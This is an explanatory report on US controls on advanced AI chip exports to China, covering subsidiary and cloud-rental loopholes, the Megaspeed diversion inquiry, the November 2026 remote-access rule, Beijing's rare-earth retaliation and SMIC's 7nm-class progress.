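### Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad

The October 2022 rule controlled AI chips by destination. A Chinese company needed a license to import an A100 into Shanghai, but its subsidiary in Singapore could buy the chip without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023. Sellers then needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which includes China.

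The difficulty began in January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved this requirement into a much larger rule. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and limits on how much computing power most other countries could import. It also put the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The rule took effect on January 13, but companies generally did not have to comply until May 15, according to Hogan Lovells.

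In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It did not formally repeal the rule or publish a replacement for another 18 months.

The license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad dated from 2023, but its text was now part of the worldwide license requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had promised not to enforce. A seller could argue that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary no longer needed a license. BIS rejected that reading on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. It wrote that the promise had never covered buyers with Chinese headquarters or parents, because the requirement for them was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg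 Traurig, describes the 2023 requirement as still fully in force.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese subsidiaries may have bought Blackwell chips without licenses during an "18-month enforcement gap," and that Trump administration officials disputed that there was ever a gap. The 18-month figure can't be right, because the guidance came only about 12 and a half months after the announcement and less than 17 months after the AI Diffusion Rule. The officials also have a reasonable legal argument, but BIS would not have needed to explain the rule if everyone had understood it in the same way.

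Nobody has published a reliable count of these purchases. Companies' spending plans give the best indication of their scale. The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that ByteDance planned to invest about $6.8 billion outside China that year, mainly to train AI models on Nvidia chips. That is a very large sum even compared with the smuggling cases, but it was a budget, not actual spending, and some of it may have been for rented computing.

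BIS guidance allowed genuine data center operators to keep using and servicing chips already in place "until further notice." Subsidiaries that had bought chips during the unclear period could keep running them, but BIS did not promise to overlook past violations.

### Renting instead of buying

A company can rent a chip's computing power without owning or moving the chip. An AI developer in Shanghai can send its data and code to a data center in Malaysia, train a model there, and download the result. BIS said in a 2009 opinion that providing computing power this way was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS reasoned that nothing crosses a border when a customer uses software or a machine remotely, as long as the customer doesn't receive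 controlled software or technology.

That made sense when the main concern was where a machine was, but it makes less sense for AI chips, because the United States wants to deny Chinese developers the computing power itself.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips that an Indonesian telecommunications firm had bought for a data center in Jakarta. The arrangement as described was legal, although Nvidia could not have sold those chips to INF Tech in China. For comparison, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which are much weaker chips.

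Across all such data centers, the amounts are far larger. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, the long delay in replacing the AI Diffusion Rule allowed billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips to reach data centers that Chinese AI companies use. The figure is vague, and it counts the whole data center even if Chinese companies rent only part of it. Renting was probably more important than smuggling for large companies because they could sign ordinary contracts for thousands of connected chips, with technical support from the manufacturer.

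### What the Megaspeed inquiry has established

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to separate legal renting from smuggling. It rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, but US officials suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At $38,000 per chip, that would be more than 300,000 chips, but no public evidence shows what share, if any, went to China.

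In an unusual step, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published an account of their Megaspeed investigation in November. According to the summary in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed its former head, Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

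Megaspeed says that it complies with US export controls and cooperated with the inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the law firm published a complete count, investigators could compare it with Nvidia's sales records. Singapore police had found no offense by mid-November but were still making inquiries, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

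On December 8, American prosecutors accused a Chinese chief executive of working with Megaspeed to divert Nvidia servers to China, according to a later report in The Straits Times. The indictment includes a photograph of Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder from the March case, visiting an American manufacturer's office in early 2025, so prosecutors seem to see the two cases as connected. The indictment is the strongest public allegation so far that Megaspeed was involved in smuggling, but no court has ruled on it.

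An Nvidia spokesperson said the company had blocked all further sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, even though BIS had neither put Megaspeed on the Entity List nor sent Nvidia a letter requiring a license (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). The government's account also dates the block to June. But Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told congressional investigators that he had ordered it in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

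The four months matter if Nvidia shipped anything to Megaspeed during them, which the public record doesn't show. There may have been two decisions, an informal stop in June and a formal one in October. Teter also said Nvidia may not have told server makers about a later block on companies connected with Alice Huang. Server makers sell many of Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia, so a block they don't know about would miss much of the trade.

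Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, who is not related to Alice Huang, testified under oath before two House committees on December 1, 2026. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." In his prepared statement, he said more narrowly that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

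Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that by the end of the day Huang had agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The Republican majority's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) makes the slightly weaker claim that he had seen accounts of smuggling and did not deny them. Both parties agree that he no longer stood by his flat denial.

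The testimony adds little about scale. Huang said he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, or why it had stopped selling to it. The committees released the full transcript on December 4, and the chairmen accused him of "willful blindness" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Their accusation doesn't show that Nvidia knew of any particular diversion.

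Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips are few for a large data center, and records contain mistakes. But 50 Blackwell chips would be worth roughly $2 million, and small losses at many sites could add up.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access to American AI technology on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The title uses "super intelligence" because, under an executive order, the government now uses that term instead of "artificial intelligence."

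The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, deals with most of the channels described above. It does four things:

- It requires a license for advanced AI chips if the seller knows they will go to a data center, in any foreign country, that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country.
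- It requires a license to send the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.
- It gives foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip, if the designer is based in one of the countries that face a license requirement.
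- It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

A "significant" amount means more than 12 million TPP, the measure of computing power that BIS also uses for single chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the count includes data centers linked closely enough to work as one system. The limit equals about 760 H200s or 333 B200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have come to about 32 million, nearly three times the limit, and INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips to at least 80 million. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to run a model for many users or carry out experiments, but not to train a model like V3 at one site in the time DeepSeek took.

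The license requirement can also arise after a data center has bought its chips. Suppose an operator in Thailand buys 1,000 B200s for local customers and a year later rents most of them to a company in Beijing. The chips haven't moved, but US export rules treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, so the operator would need a license. Operators have to check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, to tell whether the requirement applies.

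Data centers already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. CyberScoop describes the 90 days as a period for companies with pending chip sales, which doesn't match the rule's text. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day exemption. Operators that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions," an unusually vague penalty that would matter much more to a company that needs to buy new chips every few years than to one that doesn't.

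BIS reviews applications from data centers case by case. The rule therefore doesn't ban Chinese companies from renting computing power, and its effect will depend on how many licenses BIS grants. Case-by-case review can be lenient, as it was with the H200 approvals of 2026.

American companies and their foreign subsidiaries don't need the new license to send chips to their own operations in the five countries if the seller reports the shipments. This exemption covers the data centers that large American cloud companies run in Singapore and Malaysia. But it applies only to the license for those countries, so an American operator that rents more than the limit to Chinese customers still appears to fall under the separate control on data centers.

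The other exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba run such systems on a huge scale, so the exemption spares them a serious disruption to their foreign businesses. It may also be the hardest part of the rule to enforce, because the same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and a data center operator may not be able to tell which its customer is doing.

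Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the rule would have a much bigger impact on China than putting one more company on the Entity List. She is probably right, because the rule covers every large data center outside the United States that serves Chinese customers. BIS also threatened consequences for governments that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and tighter licensing. Singapore and Malaysia have much to lose from either, so the threat could achieve more than inspections by a bureau with so few agents.

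The rule's legal basis is less secure. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data center arrangements with Chinese companies were lawful. BIS had told companies since 2009 that renting out computing power was outside its regulations. It now calls the requirement a "logical extension of existing controls."

In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority to control remote access itself. Lawler told Congress that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access and that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it had not become law by the time BIS issued its rule.

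The November rule works around that problem by controlling the chips according to how their owner will use them. It can't control a chip that has never been exported. A Chinese company that rents computing power from a data center in Virginia therefore seems to fall outside the new control. Lawler's bill would give BIS clearer authority to restrict such rentals too.

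## How has the Chinese government responded?

The day after BIS released its November 2026 rule on rented computing power, China's Ministry of Commerce said it firmly opposed the rule, saying the rule disrupted global chip supply chains (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). The ministry has made similar statements about most of the American rules since 2019. The government has also paid Chinese companies to replace foreign suppliers, restricted exports of minerals that American manufacturers need, and discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

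### Paying for substitutes

The best-known source of state money is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It mostly buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants. The finance ministry, state-owned banks and other state companies supply the capital. The fund has invested in SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and many companies that make chipmaking equipment.

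| Phase | Start | Capital (billion yuan) | Roughly, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 139 | $22 billion |
| Second | 2019 | 204 | $29 billion |
| Third | 2024 | 344 | $48 billion |

The third phase is slightly larger than the first two combined, and six state-owned banks committed about a third of it.

In 2023 CSIS put total government support for the industry at more than $100 billion. The Big Fund had raised only about half of that by then, so the rest must have come from other sources, such as local governments, cheap loans and tax breaks. Since 2020, companies making chips at 28nm or below have been eligible for an exemption from corporate income tax for up to ten years. Any total is uncertain because it combines different kinds of support, such as grants, which companies spend, and shares bought by the fund, which it can sell later, sometimes at a profit.

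Some of the money was wasted. Hongxin, a company in Wuhan, planned a roughly $20 billion factory to make 14nm and 7nm chips, but ran out of money in 2020 before producing any. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against several people who ran the Big Fund, including its president, Ding Wenwu.

In March 2023 the government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers Naura and AMEC at the center of a new program for self-reliance in chips. According to CSIS, Huawei effectively leads the group and has a privileged position to influence policy. Putting these companies in one program helps the toolmakers get their machines into working factories, where they can see how the machines perform and improve them. Money alone doesn't solve this problem, because a foundry that can buy proven foreign machines has little reason to risk its wafers on new Chinese ones. Huawei needs chips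 it can't buy abroad, so it has a strong reason to get SMIC and the toolmakers to work together.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that the government was also requiring companies seeking approval to build or expand a chip factory to show that at least half of their equipment would be Chinese. Officials had not published the rule, and they relaxed it for advanced production lines that needed machines no Chinese company could supply. The US controls had already pushed factories toward Chinese equipment by making foreign suppliers unreliable.

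### Micron, gallium and germanium

China's first major retaliation against an American chip company came on May 21, 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, said Micron's memory chips had failed a security review. It told operators of "critical information infrastructure," a category that includes telecommunications and finance, to stop buying them. The regulator said the chips posed serious risks but published no evidence. Micron estimated that it could lose about half of its revenue from companies based in China, or a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue.

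Micron was a convenient target because Samsung and SK Hynix sold similar memory chips, so the ban did China little harm. The ban also gave the US government little reason to change its policy, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its rules on AI chips and chipmaking equipment five months later.

In July 2023 the government announced that exporters would need licenses for gallium and germanium from August 1. Manufacturers use gallium in radio and power chips, and germanium in optical fiber and infrared lenses. China produced about 98% of the world's raw gallium and about 60% of its germanium.

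The Chinese government tightened its export controls further on December 3, 2024, a day after BIS announced its package on equipment and high-bandwidth memory. It said it would in principle not permit exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The same notice banned exports of all dual-use items to American military users.

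The ban had less effect than it seemed to. Chinese customs data showed no direct shipments of gallium or germanium metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024, before the ban. Afterwards, Chinese officials faced the same problem with middlemen that BIS had with AI chips, as traders found other routes for some materials. Reuters reported that the United States imported 3,834 tons of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined.

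### Rare earths

Rare earths gave the Chinese government much more power over American manufacturers. Two of these 17 metals, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength at high temperatures. Electric cars, missiles and chipmaking machines use such magnets. China accounts for roughly 70% of rare-earth mining, 90% of processing and 93% of magnet manufacturing, according to CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025).

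On April 4, 2025, the Ministry of Commerce began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. CSIS describes this as retaliation for President Trump's new tariffs, not for the chip controls. In May, the two governments agreed to a 90-day tariff truce that was supposed to restore American companies' access to these materials. But China was slow to issue licenses, and some American manufacturers had to stop production. The two sides agreed on a new framework in London in June.

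### The affiliates rule

BIS reopened the dispute on September 30, 2025, by publishing the affiliates rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The rule counts indirect ownership and adds the listed owners' stakes together (Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025)). If one listed firm owned 30% of a company and another owned 25%, the company would face the same restrictions as those two firms.

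One company affected was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions at the end of September 2025, citing problems with how its Chinese chief executive ran it. A few days later, China stopped Nexperia's Chinese plant from exporting. That plant packaged about 70% of the company's chips, and carmakers soon warned that they might have to stop production. The chips were old and cheap, but carmakers couldn't quickly approve replacements.

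The Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the affiliates rule affected thousands of Chinese companies. BIS estimated that suspending it for a year would reduce license applications by only 245. Both figures could be right, because many sellers don't apply when they expect a refusal.

### How China copied the foreign direct product rule

On October 9, 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce announced its own controls on goods made in other countries. The main one, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), covers magnets and sputtering targets, the blocks of material that some deposition machines use to coat wafers. CSIS says this was the first time China had applied a foreign direct product rule. The table compares that day's rules with their American counterparts.

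| | United States | China, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with domestic content | Usually 25% of value for goods going to China | 0.1% of value |
| Foreign goods made with domestic technology | Includes chips made with American equipment | Includes magnets made with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology |
| Companies owned by listed firms | Same restrictions at 50% ownership | Permits refused in principle at 50% ownership |
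| Advanced chips | Controls on Chinese factories at 16/14nm or below, or with flash memory of 128 layers or more | Case-by-case review of goods for logic chips at 14nm or below, or memory of 256 layers or more |
| Work by citizens | Limits on helping to make advanced chips in China | Limits on helping with rare-earth projects abroad |

Suppose a German company makes a magnet with Chinese dysprosium and sells it to a Dutch toolmaker. If the dysprosium accounts for at least 0.1% of the magnet's value, the German company needs a Chinese permit. It must also give the toolmaker a declaration that describes the Chinese content and passes on the same obligations.

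The toolmaker must then work out whether its own products need permits. A motor containing the magnet might easily exceed the 0.1% threshold, but a $50 million lithography machine would need to contain $50,000 worth of the listed rare earths to reach it. The rule could therefore disrupt the supply of parts for chipmaking machines more than sales of the finished machines. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese policy, cites a source familiar with ASML who said the company was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments.

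Like the American rule, Notice 61 would have depended for its enforcement on foreign companies' need for further shipments. But the parts that covered goods made abroad were not due to take effect until December 1, so nobody saw how well Chinese officials could enforce them.

On the same day, the ministry put TechInsights, which had taken apart the Mate60 Pro's processor and Huawei's AI chip, on its "unreliable entity list." President Trump responded to the rare-earth rules by threatening an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods from November 1, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

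### The bargain of November 2025

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025 and agreed to pause the escalation. According to Bloomberg's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025), China would suspend its October rare-earth controls in exchange for what Beijing described as a US agreement to roll back expanded restrictions on Chinese companies. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, by the law firm Wiley, describes the same exchange. BIS suspended the affiliates rule from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026, with the rule set to return automatically the next day.

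The rest of the bargain went well beyond chips. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China also agreed to:

- issue general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers
- suspend the tariffs and other measures it had imposed in retaliation since March 2025
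- end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain
- let Nexperia's Chinese factories resume exports
- buy 12 million tons of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million tons in each of the next three years
- restrict exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl.

The United States agreed to cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by ten percentage points, keep other tariff increases on hold, and suspend measures against Chinese shipping. It did not promise to relax its controls on AI chips or chipmaking machines.

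China's April 2025 license requirement for seven rare earths stayed in force, as a table by the law firm Pillsbury shows. A general license can spare an exporter from applying for every shipment, but China's commerce ministry still decides who gets one. The White House was therefore too optimistic when it said the general licenses amounted to removing, in practice, the controls China had imposed since 2023.

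### What happened when the year ran out

Trump had predicted that the deal would be "very routinely extended," according to Transport Topics' *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths*. The two governments extended it, but only for two months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the new deadline on September 23, 2026, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent said they were exploring whether they could make "a bigger deal."

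The Bureau of Industry and Security then extended its suspension of the affiliates rule, and on November 9 China's Ministry of Commerce extended its suspension of the October rare-earth rules (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). Both were still suspended in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Suspended through January 10, 2027 |
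| China's October 2025 rare-earth rules | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| China's measures against 27 US organizations, from April 2025 | Suspended for two months from November 10 |
| China's license requirement for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |

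China had barred 16 of the 27 organizations from receiving dual-use goods, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The other 11 were on the unreliable entity list, which bars companies from trading with China or making new investments there (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026)). Even during the suspension, Chinese companies must apply for approval to deal with any of the 27.

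American officials were dissatisfied with how China was carrying out the deal. On November 6 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, pressed He Lifeng to deliver the rare earths and other minerals that China had promised, according to Gulf Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). China expressed "serious concern" in reply about recent American trade restrictions.

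Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. They agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability," according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). That report, from the state news agency Xinhua, mentions no agreement on chips, rare earths or the affiliates rule. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved. The meeting therefore left the January deadline in place, but the two leaders will have another chance to extend it when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15.

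### Discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips

The Chinese government has restricted purchases of some chips that the US government was willing to let companies sell. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration said it would allow H20 sales again, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia said its chips had no such "back doors," and the regulator published no evidence that they did. But the concern had some basis, because members of the US Congress were proposing to require location tracking in exported AI chips.

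Chinese officials then asked companies to justify buying H20s when Chinese chips were available, according to several news reports that August. The Financial Times reported that some officials were offended by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's remarks that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In September the newspaper reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told the largest internet companies to stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX 6000D. That is another reason for the card's weak sales, besides buyers' hopes for something better.

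In November 2025 Reuters reported a broader order that required new data centers receiving state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed. Some local governments also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers running Chinese chips, which generally use more power for the same work.

The government seems to have rationed H200 chips rather than banned them, since it let in small shipments while many more reportedly waited in Hong Kong. Rationing slightly eases Chinese developers' shortage of computing power while still protecting Huawei's and Cambricon's sales.

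Despite the pressure, companies have placed large orders for Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards. Nvidia does not plan to deliver them until 2027, so officials could still limit imports. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, told Global Times that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the switch to Chinese chips, according to Tao. This is plausible for inference, but the size of the orders suggests that many companies would rather not switch yet.

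### The antitrust case against Nvidia

China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia on December 9, 2024, a week after the US announced new export controls on chipmaking equipment and memory. The investigation concerned Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The regulator had approved the deal in 2020 on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms.

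On September 15, 2025, during US-China trade talks in Madrid, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the antitrust law and the conditions. It didn't explain how. If the case rested on Nvidia's failure to supply chips such as the A100, China would be punishing the company for obeying US law.

Chinese law allows a fine of 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales. Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 was $130.5 billion worldwide, including about $17 billion from China. The maximum fine would be about $13 billion if the regulator counted worldwide sales, or $1.7 billion if it counted only sales in China. The November 2025 deal was supposed to end such investigations (Fortune, 2025), but the White House's list of commitments doesn't name Nvidia.

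### Beijing's case

In December 2022, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the October 2022 rules, its main legal challenge to the controls. It argued that the United States was stretching the idea of national security to protect its own industry. The United States replied that WTO rules let each country judge its own security interests. The complaint had little practical chance of success because a losing country could block a ruling by appealing. The WTO's appeals body had been unable to hear cases since 2019.

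China also defends its own controls on national security grounds. Notice 61 cites China's export control law, and according to Geopolitechs, the notice applies abroad under Article 49 of the dual-use export regulations China published in October 2024. The notice exempts medical emergencies and disaster relief. The ministry has pointed out that the American control list has more than 3,000 items and China's only about 900. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the ministry, told Global Times that the controls protect China's security and help prevent wider instability (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

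This argument has considerable merit. Rare-earth magnets go into missiles and fighter jets, just as AI chips go into military computers, and Chinese officials can reasonably ask why only Washington should control goods made in other countries. However, a 0.1% threshold is much stricter than the usual American one, and Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the October rules cover a wide range of commercial goods without reference to their security uses. China agreed to suspend the rules three weeks later in exchange for tariff cuts and other concessions, which suggests that they were at least partly a bargaining tool. The same objection applies to the United States, which traded away the affiliates rule.

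### What changed in Washington

China's rare-earth controls brought visible changes in US policy, which its restrictions on Micron, gallium and germanium had not. In late May 2025, while American manufacturers were waiting for Chinese export licenses, the US government told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop selling chip design software to China without a license. It lifted that restriction in early July, after the London agreement. Later that month, Lutnick said the administration had included renewed H20 sales to China in its deal on magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for those sales, so rare earths may not fully explain that decision. The link is clearest for the affiliates rule, which BIS suspended in an explicit exchange.

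These were recent measures that the administration could reverse without giving up much. China has not used rare earths to win back EUV machines, Blackwell chips or American servicing for SMIC's advanced factories. The truce also did not prevent new controls. The rule on rented computing power took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China objected but did not restrict mineral exports in response, and on November 24 it extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban.

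Each use of the rare-earth controls gives other countries a reason to find new suppliers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department invested $400 million in MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, and guaranteed it a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for its main magnet material for ten years. But the United States had only one manufacturer of rare-earth magnets when CSIS wrote about the October 2025 rules, so replacing Chinese supply will take years.

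## How far has Chinese chipmaking advanced since 2023?

Huawei released two flagship phone processors in 2024, the Kirin 9010 and Kirin 9020. SMIC made both on N+2, the process it had used for the Mate60 Pro's chip. In November 2025, Huawei launched the Mate 80 phones with the Kirin 9030, which SMIC made on a newer process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified that process as N+3, a denser version of SMIC's 7nm-class technology, and found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

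### N+3 under the microscope

Ahmad and Wagner cut through a Kirin 9030 and, for comparison, a cheap MediaTek phone chip. TSMC makes the MediaTek chip on N6, an improved 7nm process from 2020.

| | SMIC's N+3 | TSMC's N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimeter | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |
| Gate pitch | 57nm | 57nm |
| Height of the densest cell | 228nm | 240nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 32.5nm | about 40nm |
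| Pitch of the second wiring layer | 38nm | about 57nm |

The density figures are estimates for a standard mix of two small circuits, so they describe the manufacturing process and not the number of transistors in either chip.

SMIC made its cells shorter partly by placing each gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor. TSMC's N6 process puts the contact off to the side, which takes more room. SMIC also used more multi-patterning than TSMC, which needs only double patterning for N6's lowest wires. SMIC's lowest wires are too close together for that, so it apparently prints lines about 130nm apart and quadruples their number. It seems to make the fins the same way, from lines 128nm apart.

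Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* calls SMIC's density an "indisputable technological achievement" because TSMC uses EUV machines for several layers of N6. But SMIC stayed about five years behind TSMC, which was mass-producing its first 7nm process in 2018 and N6 in 2020. SMIC's comparable processes reached Huawei's phones in 2023 and 2025.

### Why the tightest wires don't make a leading process

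Ahmad and Wagner put the density of SMIC's N+3 process 38% below that of the densest cells in Intel's much more advanced 18A process. SMIC's lowest layer of wiring is tighter, at 32.5nm compared with 36nm in Intel's newest laptop processors, which are made on 18A. But those wires only connect transistors within a cell, and the number of transistors that fit on a chip also depends on the gate pitch, the height of the cells and the wiring above them. Intel has also moved the power lines to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room on the front, so it can space the wires there further apart.

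The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the best Android phone chips of three years earlier, but it is further behind on energy efficiency. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5, making it more than five times as efficient. The manufacturing process accounts for only part of this gap. Huawei's fastest core does about as much work per clock cycle as an Arm design from 2021, so it would probably trail Apple's even if TSMC made it.

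SMIC can still make its chips denser without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process, which SMIC hasn't announced, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimeter, the same density their method gives for TSMC's 5nm process. WikiChip Fuse uses a different method and estimates 171 million for TSMC's process. N+4 would need quadruple patterning on more layers, and would probably take longer to develop than N+3 did and leave less room for error.

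Another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, may also soon make chips with SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing them to Hua Hong because the Chinese government told it to. Controls aimed only at SMIC would then achieve less.

### SMIC's capacity and its customers

SMIC doesn't publish its 7nm-class output, and its company-wide results are a poor guide to it. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC's revenue rose 33.9% from a year earlier to a record $3.19 billion, and its factories ran at 97.3% of capacity, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). That capacity was 1.117 million 200mm-equivalent wafers a month, or about 496,000 of the 300mm wafers used for advanced chips.

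Most of those wafers must carry older chips. 凤凰网 calculates that SMIC earned about $1,008 per 200mm wafer, or about $2,270 per 300mm wafer, while Apple paid TSMC about $10,000 for a 7nm wafer. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, credited the strong quarter to AI-related chips such as specialty memory and controllers, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-controlled Global Times. These chips support AI processors but are much simpler to make.

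The results do show that SMIC can charge more. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that the company told customers in August to expect "fairer pricing." By November the price increases were taking effect in batches, according to the brokerage note *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026). Zhao said the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that would last until at least mid-2028.

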